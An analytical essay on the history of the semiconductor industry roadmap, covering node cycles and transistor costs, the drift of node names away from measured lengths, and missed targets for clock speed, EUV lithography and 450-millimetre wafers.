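Each new node makes a square centimetre of silicon more expensive to process. Over long periods, however, the cost per square centimetre of working silicon stayed close to constant, because chipmakers occasionally moved to larger wafers, which lowered the cost per area, and a growing share of the chips worked. The area per transistor halves at every node, so the cost of a transistor falls by about 21 percent a year on a three-year cycle and by almost 30 percent on a two-year cycle. Memory got cheaper faster than this even on the old cycle, because designers also packed the memory cells more tightly. According to Doering, the 1999 roadmap, with its three-year steps, implied a fall of roughly 18 percent a year, which is close to the 21 percent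 calculated here.

Intel's figures for a later period show that the faster cycle reduced transistor costs less than the formula predicts. Between 2002 and 2012 the company introduced a new node every two years, but average transistor area shrank by only 38 percent each time, not 50, mainly because the wiring in its processors became more complex. Processing costs per area rose by 5 to 8 percent a year. As a result, the cost of a transistor fell by 14 to 18 percent a year, less than the formula gives even for a three-year cycle. Flamm finds it puzzling that the reported shrink is identical at every node and suspects that Intel used a long-run trend instead of measured averages. Still, the figures are consistent with Doering's doubt about how much improvement could be ready in two years.

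### Flamm's estimate of the effect on prices

Flamm's 2009 study tried to work out how much the faster cycle had contributed to the fall in chip prices. Its starting point was a set of quality-adjusted prices, which track the cost of a given level of performance. If a new processor costs the same as last year's but is twice as good, its quality-adjusted price has halved. These are some of the average annual changes, in percent:

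| Product | 1991–95 | 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | −40.4 | −61.9 |
| DRAM | −7.8 | −53.5 |
| Other logic chips | −6.8 | −19.1 |
| Power transistors | −0.8 | −10.3 |
| Optoelectronics | +3.3 | −10.0 |
| Diodes and other single components | +4.3 | −9.0 |

Microprocessor performance that cost $100 in 1991 would have cost about $13 in 1995 and about 27 cents in 1999.

The bottom rows show that diode prices also went from rising to falling in the same years, even though a diode is a single component and its maker gains little from printing finer lines. Something other than the node cycle, such as weaker demand or stronger competition, was probably pushing down prices across the industry, and it may have pushed down microprocessor prices too.

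Flamm concentrated on microprocessors, which had the fastest price declines. Flamm used a model of manufacturing costs to estimate how much prices would have fallen if chipmakers had made the same design on each new node, then subtracted this from the total fall and attributed the rest to other causes, chiefly better design. Roughly half of the decline came from cheaper manufacturing. Within that half, Flamm attributed "perhaps one-sixth to one-third" to the change from three-year to two-year nodes.

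The upper figure is easy to check. Over six years, the cost of a transistor halves three times on a two-year cycle and twice on a three-year cycle, so one halving in three is due to the faster cycle. One would expect the lower figure if the faster cycle had applied for only about half of the period.

A sixth to a third of one half is a twelfth to a sixth, so the faster cycle accounted for roughly 8 to 17 percent of the total fall in microprocessor prices. Flamm calls its role "significant but not predominant", which seems fair. He notes that the estimate is somewhat low because smaller transistors are also faster, a gain that the model attributes to design.

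The share is larger if the question is why prices fell *faster* than before. Applied to a decline of 62 percent a year, 8 to 17 percent is about 5 to 10 percentage points. The annual decline had steepened by about 22 points since the early 1990s, so the node cycle could explain between a quarter and a half of the steepening. (This is rough, since percentage declines compound and do not strictly add up.)

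This evidence measures the effect of the faster cycle, not of the roadmap. Crediting the roadmap with any of that effect requires showing that the cycle would have stayed slower without it, and Flamm's evidence for that is much thinner. SEMATECH set out to shorten the cycle, the roadmap was its means of coordination, and the cycle shortened. Flamm concludes in 2009 that the roadmap "appears to have succeeded" in changing the tempo, and in 2021 that coordination "apparently succeeded". But Flamm also grants that competition was intensifying worldwide and that introducing new technology faster was a logical response. There was no second chip industry without a roadmap to serve as a comparison. Flamm also had a stake in the story, as one of the officials who shaped the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies and later as a consultant to the consortium.

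### Margins, competition and Intel

Competition can lower prices without any change in technology. If a processor costs $40 to make and sells for $200, a new competitor can force the price down to $100 with no change in how the processor is made. Intel faced such a competitor, AMD, in the late 1990s. Flamm's method cannot separate the effect of competition from that of better design, because both are included in the remainder.

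Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, used data on Intel's operations and found that the company's markups on microprocessors had shrunk substantially. Flamm cites later work by Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, who argue that changing margins may have played a significant role in the fall in prices. This weakens the link between prices and technology but does not disprove the two-year cycle, and the same three economists found support for faster innovation among the makers of chip equipment. Shrinking margins can also explain only part of a long fall in prices, since a company cannot keep cutting its margin indefinitely.

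*A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* (Pillai, 2013) avoids the problem by measuring how fast processors ran standard software instead of what they cost. By this measure, Intel's and AMD's processors improved by about 28 percent a year from 1971 to 1989, 50 percent from 1990 to 2000, and 23 percent from 2001 to 2008. In Pillai's model, the rate of improvement depends on how quickly equipment makers such as Nikon, Canon and ASML introduce tools that can make smaller transistors, and on how well processor designers use the additional transistors. Pillai concludes that the equipment makers caused the acceleration of the 1990s and that design caused the slowdown after 2000.

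This result gives some support to the view that the roadmap mattered, because equipment makers were the companies that most needed its dates. But the model takes the pace of equipment innovation as given and doesn't explain it. Equipment makers may have sped up because they knew from a roadmap what to build, or because Intel and the memory makers were pressing them for tools, and processor performance would look the same in either case.

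The two-year cycle began as Intel's effort to catch up with the memory makers. Intel had left the memory business in 1985, and memory had been the product that drove its manufacturing forward. By Flamm's 2021 calculation, the company was two years behind the memory makers in 1989, three years behind in 1991 and one year behind in 1995, and it drew level at 250 nanometres in 1997. It caught up by introducing nodes every two years while the memory makers still took three. On Flamm's dates, they reached 350 nanometres in 1994 and 250 in 1997. The two-year cycle became the industry's pace only after Intel had caught up and kept introducing nodes every two years.

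In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, the historian Christophe Lécuyer (2020) gives Intel a much more deliberate role. He argues that Gordon Moore designed Moore's law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. Intel could keep to the law only if other firms developed the materials and machines it needed, so Moore and close associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the national and international roadmaps to fix the "direction and cadence" of innovation. In Lécuyer's account, skilful management of the roadmaps made Intel more competitive and helped it dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

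Much of this fits what participants reported. Moore chaired the committee behind the 1992 roadmap, and Intel engineers held important positions in the later editions. Intel also had more to gain than most companies if suppliers delivered on schedule. The printed dates fit less well. If Intel had used the roadmap to impose its own two-year cadence, the tables should have shown two-year steps, but beyond the next node they kept showing three-year steps. The headline figure was also the half-pitch of DRAM, which Intel no longer made. Perhaps the tables mattered less to Intel than the working groups, where its engineers could tell suppliers what the company would need, but that is a guess.

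Lécuyer and Flamm both think the roadmap mattered, but they disagree about who benefited. Doering's answer to Jorgenson challenges their shared view, because it implies that companies would have raced each other even without a shared document.

### A self-fulfilling prophecy?

At the same National Research Council symposium, Flamm suggested that Moore's law may have been a "self-fulfilling prophecy" that came true because everybody in the industry expected it to. A company that expects its rivals to double their transistor counts on schedule has to plan for the same schedule, whether or not it is the most profitable one. Its rivals reason the same way, so the doubling happens on time. Flamm thinks chip companies planned this way well before there was a roadmap.

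Mollick (2006) argues in *Establishing Moore's Law* that the law looks like one accurate prediction because people revised it whenever the industry changed. Moore's own 1975 revision, to a doubling every two years, matched the outcome only loosely. He expected the slower rate to begin by about 1980, after charge-coupled devices, a new type of memory chip, had used up the remaining gains from clever layout. The new chips failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and the slowdown came almost immediately. Moore was right about the later rate, but chips held fewer components than he had forecast. Later writers changed the two years to 18 months, and the chips used to test the law changed as well.

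The same objection applies to the roadmap, whose dates also changed after the fact. The self-fulfilling prophecy argument has a more basic problem for the late 1990s, because if the forecast of three-year steps had fulfilled itself, the industry would have kept to a three-year cycle instead of moving to a two-year one.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, based on Doering's description of the roadmap as a stake in the ground. On that reading, the roadmap predicted too slow a pace but still influenced the actual one, because companies tried to beat its dates.

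The roadmap could more directly help by removing obstacles. Flamm told the panel that its participants identified "showstoppers", missing pieces of technology that would hold up a whole generation, and tried to get people working on them. A chipmaker cannot keep to a two-year cycle if the resist it needs takes three years to develop. Most plausibly, rivalry made companies want to go faster and the roadmap helped their many suppliers keep up. Nobody has measured how much slower the industry would have been without that help.

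### Why nobody slowed down

The two-year cycle was expensive because each new generation required large fixed spending on research and factories, and companies now had only two years to earn it back before the next one. Flamm reports repeated calls to slow down for the sake of profits, but companies did not act on them.

Flamm's explanation is about incentives. A company that slows down gains no competitive advantage if the others slow down too, and may lose a great deal if they do not. Invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose that a two-year cycle costs each of two equal chipmakers $1 billion a year more than a three-year one, and that a company which falls behind loses $2 billion a year in profit to its rival. If both slow down, each is $1 billion better off. But if one keeps going, the other loses $2 billion by slowing down and saves only $1 billion. And if one slows down, the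 other can take $2 billion from it by spending $1 billion to stay fast. Whatever the rival does, it pays to keep going, so both keep going and both are poorer for it. (Proposals to pace AI development have to deal with the same incentives.)

The roadmap could not solve this problem because it did not bind companies to dates, and companies kept their real schedules secret. A forecast of three-year steps therefore did not assure a company that its rivals would take three years, and every company had seen the last such forecast fail.

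The industry also had not built its cooperation to slow the pace. At the 2001 panel, a participant asked why chipmakers could coordinate research so well but not their investment in factories. George Scalise of SIA replied that companies collaborated to gain the technical means to compete vigorously, and that manufacturing was one of the ways they competed. Companies could help each other's suppliers solve a shared problem and still race, but agreeing on a slower pace would have meant giving up the race and trusting competitors to do the same.

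The pace eventually slowed without an agreement. Intel had built the two-year rhythm into its marketing, and from 2007 called it "tick-tock", with a new node one year and a new processor design the next. Flamm dates the end of the cycle to 2014, when Intel introduced its 14-nanometre node. Between the previous node and that one, Intel's cost of processing a given area of silicon rose by 14 percent a year, about twice the earlier rate. Intel acknowledged the end of tick-tock in its 2016 annual report, and its next node came nearly five years after the 14-nanometre one.

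## How node names lost their measured meaning

In the 1990s, a node name gave a measured length on the chip, which anyone with a good enough microscope could check. By the time the two-year cycle ended with Intel's 14-nanometre node, the "14" no longer referred to any length on the chip. The change took about 15 years, and the roadmap committee documented most of it, usually with some irritation.

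### A length that toolmakers could use

The 1999 ITRS glossary defined a technology node as the ground rules of a process "governed by the smallest feature printed". It gave two candidates for that feature. For DRAM, it was the half-pitch of the dense lines in the first layer of wiring, because memory makers want the smallest economical chip. For processors, it was the gate length, which largely determines speed. The committee kept the DRAM half-pitch as the main indicator of a node, but the Japanese text of the 1999 *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* already called the node only an "indicator", because its link to DRAM was weakening.

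In its 2000 update of the *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, the committee made it an explicit part of the definition that each node shrinks to about 0.7 times the size of the previous one, or to half over two nodes. The old series of names (130, 100, 70, 50) did not quite fit this rule. Starting from 180 nanometres, halving every two nodes gives 127, 90, 64 and 45, so the committee proposed 90 in place of 100 and 65 in place of 70. The 2003 edition kept the rule and the DRAM half-pitch. It also let regions that had already published the old series keep using it, which left two official sets of names.

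A toolmaker could do a lot with a node defined in this way, because a length can go into an equation. The finest half-pitch that an exposure tool can print in one step is

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k₁ reflects how hard the process is pushing the optics. For dense lines k₁ cannot go below 0.25, and getting near that limit takes special masks and better resists.

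For the 130-nanometre node and a lens with an aperture of 0.7, 193-nanometre light gives a k₁ of 130 × 0.7 / 193, or 0.47, which is comfortable. The older 248-nanometre light gives 0.37, which is harder but possible. Burggraaf (2000), in *1999 ITRS*, reported that the industry then thought either 193-nanometre light or 248-nanometre light with a phase-shifting mask might print this half-pitch in 2002. At 90 nanometres, the older light would need a k₁ of 0.25, right at the limit. A company that sold only 248-nanometre tools could therefore work out roughly when it would need a new product.

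Even then, the name covered more than one length. In the 1997 edition, the 130-nanometre node had processor gates 100 nanometres long. In the 1999 edition, the same node had 85-nanometre gates, because gates were shrinking faster than wiring. Anyone who read the table could see this change.

### The "90-nanometre" chips of 2003

Processor makers began announcing 90-nanometre manufacturing in 2003, a year before the roadmap expected the 90-nanometre node, but the half-pitch of the wiring on their chips was 110 to 120 nanometres. The committee asked leading manufacturers what they meant by "90-nanometre". According to the 2003 *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, the companies were using an "indexed" node, the average of the half-pitch and the printed gate length.

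For example, the roadmap listed a half-pitch of 120 nanometres and a printed gate length of 65 nanometres for processors in 2003. Their average is 92.5 nanometres, or 87.5 with a half-pitch of 110, and both round to 90 to the nearest ten.

Averaging half-pitch and gate length had some logic, since half-pitch affects density and gate length affects speed, but the result was of little use to toolmakers. A 120-nanometre half-pitch and a 60-nanometre gate average 90 nanometres, as do a 100-nanometre half-pitch and an 80-nanometre gate, yet the two chips need different equipment. The companies had also picked a formula that made them look a year early.

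The committee responded by adding a prefix to its own node names. The label "hp90" meant that the tightest half-pitch in the industry, which was still DRAM's, had reached 90 nanometres. This made the roadmap's tables unambiguous, but companies could still choose any name for their processes in press releases.

### Why the 2005 edition dropped the node

A single node number described the industry well while memory makers led and processor makers followed. By 2005 memory no longer led on every measure, and the industry's node could have been given as any of four numbers. The ITRS tables for that year listed a half-pitch of 80 nanometres for DRAM, 90 for processors and 76 for flash, and a finished gate length of 32 nanometres for processors.

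The committee measured half-pitch on different features for different types of chip. For DRAM and processors it used metal lines with contacts, the points where a line connects to another layer, and for flash it used polysilicon lines without contacts. Flash makers had also found ways to double the number of bits electrically without printing finer lines, a gain that no half-pitch could reflect.

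The committee concluded that highlighting a single driver would be "misleading" and stopped using the term "technology node". It kept the measurements, each in its own row. It also complained that companies claimed "node acceleration" in many press releases using other criteria that they often did not define, and hoped they would at least say what they were measuring.

ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2009) repeated the earlier complaint about node names almost word for word, but now said that the confusion "continues to be an issue". From 2007 the committee required only the year of first production at the top of every table, and no longer the DRAM half-pitch. The half-pitch for 2009 was 38 nanometres for flash, 52 for DRAM and 54 for processors, which further strengthened the case for giving each its own row.

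Still, "node" was the one word from the roadmap that journalists, investors and customers knew. Once the committee stopped defining it, nobody had an official definition to check a company's claim against.

### "16/14" next to 40

By 2010 the committee was putting the companies' node names in quotation marks. A slide from its Japanese workshop that March, STRJ (2010), matched "22nm" in 2011 with a half-pitch of 38 nanometres and a finished gate length of 24 nanometres. *The Node Is Nonsense*, a feature in IEEE Spectrum, reports that Intel's actual 22-nanometre chips had a gate length of 26 nanometres and a half-pitch of 40 nanometres. Their fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that the gate wraps around, were 8 nanometres wide. None of these dimensions is 22 nanometres, and Gargini, who had chaired the roadmap committee, told the magazine that the node number had by then "absolutely no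 meaning".

ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition Executive Summary* (2013) put node names back in the main table, as a row of labels in quotation marks. The committee said "Node Naming" was there "for alignment purposes only". The table below lists these labels with the lengths for the same years, in nanometres. The third column, which is not in the roadmap, divides the logic half-pitch by the label.

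| Year | Label | Half-pitch ÷ label | Logic half-pitch | DRAM half-pitch | Processor gate length | Fin width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | "16/14" | 2.5–2.9 | 40 | 28 | 20 | 7.6 |
| 2015 | "10" | 3.2 | 32 | 24 | 17 | 7.2 |
| 2017 | "7" | 3.6 | 25 | 20 | 14 | 6.8 |
| 2019 | "5" | 4.0 | 20 | 17 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 2021 | "3.5" | 4.6 | 16 | 14 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 2023 | "2.5" | 5.2 | 13 | 12 | 8 | 5.7 |
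| 2025 | "1.8" | 5.6 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 5.4 |

The half-pitch was more than twice the node label in 2013, and the committee expected it to be four times the label by 2019. From "5" onwards, the label is smaller than every length in the table, including fin width.

Each label in the sequence 14, 10, 7, 5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.8 is still about 0.7 times the one before. The logic half-pitch shrinks only to about 0.8 times its previous value at each step, because the committee expected it to take six years to halve. So the companies had kept reducing the number in the name by the old ratio every two years after the roadmap had stopped expecting the wiring to shrink that fast.

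Reading the node names as lengths overstates progress. If they were lengths, going from "16/14" to "5" would fit 8 to 10 times as many circuits in the same area. The half-pitch goes from 40 to 20 nanometres, which allows only 4 times as many. The table's figures for logic gate density also rise fourfold, from about 4 million to 16 million per square millimetre.

The equation for exposure tools gives the finest half-pitch that one exposure can print. For extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 0.33, that limit is 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 10 nanometres. A toolmaker who took "5 nanometres" literally would conclude that the chip was impossible to make in one exposure, although a half-pitch of 20 nanometres is well within reach.

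### Why the names kept shrinking

Chipmakers already competed to beat the roadmap's targets "to secure industry leadership", in the words of the 2003 tables. A node name reduced the comparison between chipmakers to one number that customers or investors could remember, and a smaller number looked better.

Companies also had a legitimate reason to keep changing the name, because chips were still improving in ways that the half-pitch did not show. Straining the silicon, for example, let current flow faster without a much shorter gate, and fins reduced leakage. According to the 2013 edition, the half-pitch of logic chips had stayed at 40 nanometres since 2010. A company that named its process after the half-pitch of its wiring would therefore have had to reuse the same number for chips with new transistors, even though they were clearly a new generation.

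A company that named its process accurately would also have been the only one doing so. Suppose two companies offer equally good processes with a 28-nanometre half-pitch, and one calls its process "28" while the other calls it "14". Customers who know only the names will think the first company is two generations behind. That company gains nothing from its accuracy unless its rival switches too. All the labels in the 2013 table are too small, whereas we would expect some to be too large if the names had merely stopped tracking the wiring dimensions. This suggests that the commercial incentive explains much of the gap.

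### A protest, a renaming and a proposal

The roadmap's successor, IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (IRDS, 2020), objected openly to the industry's node names in a figure titled "Industry unrealistic node nomenclature". *Semiconductor industry now “barely in the 18 nm generation” according to IEEE* (Frazzoli, 2020) reported the IRDS's argument that the current "5-nanometer" generation was really the 18-nanometre node under the correct definition. That is close to the 2013 table's forecast for 2019, which gave half-pitches of 17 nanometres for DRAM and 20 for logic. The roadmap had therefore forecast the lengths rather well, but the node names companies advertised did not match them.

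Intel's 10-nanometre process was roughly as dense as its competitors' 7-nanometre ones, so the name made Intel look a generation behind. In July 2021 Intel renamed the next version of that process "Intel 7" and the process it had been calling 7-nanometre "Intel 4". Dropping the unit of length was an improvement, but Intel had only matched its rivals' numbers, without giving customers a better way to compare the chips.

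Another option was to count transistors. In 2017 Mark Bohr of Intel formally proposed a density measure, in millions of transistors per square millimetre, reviving variants that others had used and abandoned (WikiChip's *MTr/mm²* gives this history). Because simple circuits pack more tightly than complicated ones, the measure combines a very small standard cell with a very large one:

density = w × (transistors in small cell / its area) + (1 − w) × (transistors in large cell / its area)

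The weight w fixes the mix, so that a company cannot simply report its densest circuit.

In 2020 Philip Wong and colleagues proposed a broader version in the journal *Proceedings of the IEEE*. It used three densities, for logic transistors, for DRAM cells and for the connections between processor and main memory, since moving data between the two takes time and energy. The journalist Samuel K. Moore, in *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*, gives their figures for the leading technology of the time as 38 million, 383 million and 12,000 per square millimetre. At 38 million per square millimetre, each logic transistor occupies on average the area of a square about 160 nanometres on a side, much larger than the single-digit node names suggest.

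Density can keep rising when engineers stack transistors or improve layouts, whereas a length can shrink only so far. It also describes something customers pay for. But it would not help a toolmaker much, since a given density can come from finer lines or from a cleverer layout. The companies would also have to cooperate. An analyst at SemiWiki liked Intel's measure but pointed out that the necessary data are often missing when a company first discloses a process. Unless all four leading makers of logic chips adopted the measure, analysts would have to keep working with whatever dimensions they could get. The analyst suggested to Intel that a neutral body such as IEEE should make it a standard.

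By 2026 analysts commonly compare densities, but chipmakers still use node names. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, sells a process called N2, and Intel sells one called 18A, for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nanometres. The 2013 table had "1.8" as its label for 2025, the year Intel started producing 18A.

### Did anyone need a common name?

Chip manufacturing kept improving after 2005 even though companies used node names to sell chips, and the people who made technical decisions did not depend on the names. A company that orders chips from a contract manufacturer gets detailed design rules with the real dimensions, and can test sample chips before it commits. Toolmakers could look up the half-pitch, gate length and fin width in separate rows of the roadmap, which served them better than a single number had.

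I think this reply is right about insiders.

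## Targets the industry missed: clock speed, extreme ultraviolet light and larger wafers

The roadmap's tables give targets for specific years, so they can be checked against what happened, unlike modern node names, which don't correspond to a length on the chip. The industry beat its early targets for line width but missed those for processor speed, extreme ultraviolet lithography and larger wafers, each for a different reason.

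### A target the industry beat

The 1992 table listed features of 0.10 micrometres (100 nanometres) for 2007. In the 2005 edition of the ITRS, the DRAM half-pitch for 2007 was 65 nanometres, and the 2007 edition kept that figure.

The 1992 table had a single column for feature size and did not separate half-pitch from gate length. But it paired each feature size with a generation of memory chip, so the DRAM half-pitch is the closest match. By that measure, the industry reached 100 nanometres in about 2003, four years early. Using gate length would make the 1992 forecast look even more cautious, since the 2005 edition gave 25 nanometres for processor gates in 2007.

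The forecast looks better when measured in bits per square centimetre. The 1992 table projected a 16-gigabit chip of 10 square centimetres for 2007, or 1.6 gigabits per square centimetre. By 2003, the *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* projected a 2-gigabit chip of 0.97 square centimetres for the same year, or about 2.1 gigabits per square centimetre. That is only 30 percent more, although the finer lines alone should have raised density by a factor of (100/65)², or 2.4. The 1992 groups had underestimated progress in lithography and overestimated progress in memory-cell design, and the two errors largely cancelled.

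### Clock speed

A processor works in steps, and a clock signal sets their pace. At one gigahertz, the clock ticks a billion times a second. The table gives the maximum on-chip clock speed, in gigahertz, in three successive editions of the roadmap.

| Year | 2003 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 2005 | 5.2 | 5.2 | – |
| 2007 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
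| 2013 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 7.3 |
| 2018 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 10.7 |
| 2020 | – | 73.1 | 12.4 |

The 2005 edition repeated the 2003 clock speed forecasts for every year that both covered. The 2007 edition halved the forecast for 2007 and cut the expected growth rate after that from about 17 to about 8 percent a year. Together, these changes lowered the forecast for 2020 by a factor of six.

Processor speeds had fallen behind the forecasts well before that. Intel's Pentium 4 peaked at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and the fastest desktop processors of 2020 ran at a little over 5 gigahertz. Even the reduced forecast for 2020 was more than double the actual speed.

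The obstacle was heat. Leaving leakage aside, the power that a chip turns into heat is roughly

power = a × N × C × V² × f

where N is the number of transistors, a is the share of them that switch at each tick, C is the capacitance of each (how much charge it takes to switch it), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out why shrinking a transistor need not make a chip hotter. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) goes through the argument. If every length and the voltage fall by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit on the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as fast. The energy per switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the square of the voltage by a factor of 2, so each switch takes about 1/2.8 of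 the energy. Multiplying these gives 2 × 1.4 / 2.8 = 1, so the heat per square centimetre stays the same.

This works only if the voltage keeps falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, which must fall with the supply voltage for the transistor to stay fast. But a lower threshold lets more current leak through a transistor that is supposed to be off. Dennard's paper already pointed out that this leakage would not scale. Once the voltage stops falling, the same shrink doubles the heat per square centimetre with every generation.

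Designers had also raised clock speeds faster than Dennard's rules assumed. Until 2000, the roadmap's model assumed that clock speed would double with each generation. Faster transistors accounted for a factor of 1.4, and the rest came from dividing the work into shorter steps. The National Research Council puts the physical limit of air cooling at about 130 watts per processor, and even approaching it takes massive heat sinks and fans.

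The targets in the 2005 edition's tables were inconsistent with one another. Between 2008 and 2020, the number of transistors on a 246-square-millimetre processor was to rise 16-fold and the clock speed 6.7-fold. Each transistor would be about a quarter as long, with perhaps a quarter of the capacitance. The voltage was to fall from 1.0 to 0.7 volts, roughly halving V². If the same share of transistors switched at each tick, power would rise by a factor of 16 × 0.25 × 0.49 × 6.7, or about 13. A processor that used the full 198 watts allowed in 2008 would therefore need about 2,600 watts by 2020, when the allowance was still 198.

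This is a rough calculation, and designers did find ways to switch off idle parts of a chip. But nobody had a plan for a thirteenfold saving. The contradiction was in the overall tables, which the committee used to check that the chapters agreed with each other.

### Why the cut took until 2007

Sebastian Nickel compared these editions in *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* and found the delay puzzling. The industry had known about leakage for decades, and the 2001 edition discussed it. The chapter on processors also listed several reasons why clock speeds could not keep doubling with each generation, but the list did not include the maximum power a chip could dissipate until 2007.

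Between 2005 and 2007, the forecast supply voltage for fast processors in 2020 went from 0.7 to 0.65 volts. This is slightly more ambitious, so the tables don't support Nickel's claim that supply voltages became much more pessimistic in 2007, at least compared with 2005. The committee cut its clock forecast without changing its voltage forecast much, which makes it less likely that a new discovery about transistors prompted the cut.

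Nickel asked several people in the industry whether the earlier figures were failed predictions or just ambitious targets. Most replied with technical explanations of what had gone wrong. Only Dennard addressed the question, and he declined to separate wishful thinking from hard facts, writing that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

Andrew Kahng, who co-chaired the design working group and worked on the numbers, gives a better explanation of the revision in a 2013 paper (Kahng, in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*). After 2001, the group limited projected growth in clock speed to the rate at which transistors improved, which the device group put at 17 percent a year. In 2007, it accepted a power limit of 130 watts, set by the market, and reduced the projected growth to 8 percent a year.

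By then the speeds of actual products were visibly levelling off, but the group did not forecast zero growth. According to Kahng, it felt that a flat line "would stall device and circuit innovation" that other kinds of chip needed. Even 8 percent annual growth would have exceeded the power limit, so the group added an assumption that the share of transistors switching at each clock tick would fall by 5 percent a year, a reduction Kahng calls "magic".

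This explains why the 2007 figures were still too high. It doesn't directly explain the earlier ones, but the same motive probably contributed. Lowering the clock target would have removed a reason to fund faster transistors, and in 2003 the working group could still hope that somebody would solve the heat problem. The old numbers also stayed in the roadmap partly because the clock row was tied by default to transistor speed in another table.

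### Extreme ultraviolet light

Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so an EUV lithography machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin.

*Review of the 2001 ITRS update* reports that in 2001 the experts considered the 45-nanometre node, then due in 2010, beyond the reach of optical lithography, and expected to need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light or a method that used electrons. That same year Doering told a National Research Council panel that a commercial EUV system might exist "by 2008 or earlier" and could then serve until the end of the roadmap in 2016.

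In the 2005 edition, EUV was the first choice for 32 nanometres, due in 2013. ITRS (2015) listed EUV as one of several options for lines finer than 20 nanometres, which it expected in processors by 2017. Samsung announced production with EUV in October 2018, and TSMC began volume production in 2019. EUV arrived five or six years later than the 2005 edition projected and about a decade later than Doering estimated, although his estimate was for the first commercial machine, which normally comes some years before volume production.

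The light source was a large part of the problem because for years it was too weak to expose wafers fast enough for economical production.

But chipmakers could wait, because optical lithography got much further than the experts had expected. The finest half-pitch it can print in one pass is 0.25 × λ / NA, where λ is the light's wavelength and NA is the lens's numerical aperture. In air the aperture cannot exceed 1, so the limit for 193-nanometre light is about 48 nanometres. That is just short of 45, which makes the 2001 opinion look reasonable. Putting water between the lens and the wafer raised the aperture to 1.35 and lowered the limit to 36 nanometres. Factories then printed denser patterns in several passes, which lowers the limit to 18 nanometres if the spacing is halved and 9 if it is quartered.

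Chipmakers therefore met their line-width targets without the technology the roadmap had specified for them. Much the same had happened at 0.35 micrometres in the 1990s. Doering gave the panel an older example from when he joined Texas Instruments. Features then measured about 2 micrometres, and engineers predicted that optical lithography would reach its limit at about 1 micrometre, but by 2001 it was producing features of 0.1 micrometres.

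Each additional pass required by the delay costs money and can introduce errors. The fast pace also caused problems for suppliers. According to the *Review of the 2001 ITRS update*, the two-year cycle had left mask makers less time for development, and they were falling behind on the precision that chipmakers required. A new lithography would also need new masks, resists and inspection tools.

### The 450-millimetre wafer

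Chipmakers began moving from 200- to 300-millimetre wafers around 2001. The next step, to 450 millimetres, would have given each wafer 2.25 times the area. The roadmap's 2003 edition projected that the larger wafers would be needed in 2011 or 2012, and the 2005 edition gave the date as 2012. The industry never made the move, and in 2026 the most advanced factories still use 300-millimetre wafers.

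The industry had warnings from the start. *2005 ITRS Meeting Assesses the IC Industry's Rapid Advance into Nanotech*, a July 2005 announcement of the roadmap's summer conference, said that larger wafers faced economic hurdles, especially for the suppliers of wafers, equipment and measuring instruments. It added that the industry was already behind the usual 12-year development cycle for a new wafer size.

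Suppliers had good reason to hesitate. A chipmaker needs only 1/2.25, or 44 percent, as many of the larger wafers to get the same area of silicon. The supplier has to redesign its whole product line, and if the new 450-millimetre machines handle as many wafers an hour as the old ones did, it then sells 56 percent fewer of them. It could make up the lost revenue by charging 2.25 times as much per machine, but then the chipmaker would save very little on equipment.

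The saving was also smaller than the increase in area would suggest. A furnace treats a whole wafer at once, but an exposure tool prints a small field at a time, so its cost per square centimetre hardly changes with wafer size. If lithography makes up 35 percent of processing cost, as in the 1992 budget, and every other step costs 40 percent more per wafer, the total cost per square centimetre falls by about 25 percent. If lithography makes up half the cost, it falls by only 19 percent. The repeated printing that kept optical lithography in use raised lithography's share of the cost, and so made larger wafers less attractive.

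The 2005 edition did not specify who would pay for the move to 450-millimetre wafers, although the move already had a target date. It called for suppliers and chipmakers to cooperate to "identify appropriate funding mechanisms". In 2011 five chipmakers, including Intel, Samsung and TSMC, formed a consortium in Albany, New York, to develop the new equipment. But ASML, the leading maker of exposure tools, suspended its 450-millimetre work in late 2013 because it was unclear when customers would want the machines. The consortium ended a few years later.

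Suppliers would not finish the machines for larger wafers without firm demand, and chipmakers did not commit to buying enough of them. Suppliers had reason to be careful, since some had lost money by developing tools too early for the previous wafer size. A few very large chipmakers would have gained most from the move to larger wafers, while dozens of equipment companies bore the cost.

### Why these targets failed and line width did not

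All of these dates came from the assumption that an old trend would continue. The clock speed targets extended a rate of improvement in transistors, and the wafer date came from an economic model based on the historical fall in costs. The half-pitch targets relied on the same assumption, which worked well there for a long time.

The targets differed in what the industry could do when the expected solution failed. For line width, chipmakers had substitutes. When EUV was late, they could use water or print in several passes, and each method was worth paying for because it let them make a better product straight away. They had no comparable way to remove heat from a fast processor at an acceptable price, so designers put several slower processors on one chip instead. This raised performance but meant giving up on the clock speed target.

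The industry missed its target for 450-millimetre wafers because the companies that would have had to do the work were not the ones that would have gained from it, rather than because of a similar physical barrier. More funding could probably have solved this problem, but companies did not provide it just because a target date had been published.

### Does "not a forecast" excuse the errors?

In 2005 the committee said the roadmap was less a forecast than a guide to where research should focus. If that is right, a missed date is not a failure as long as people did useful work because of it.

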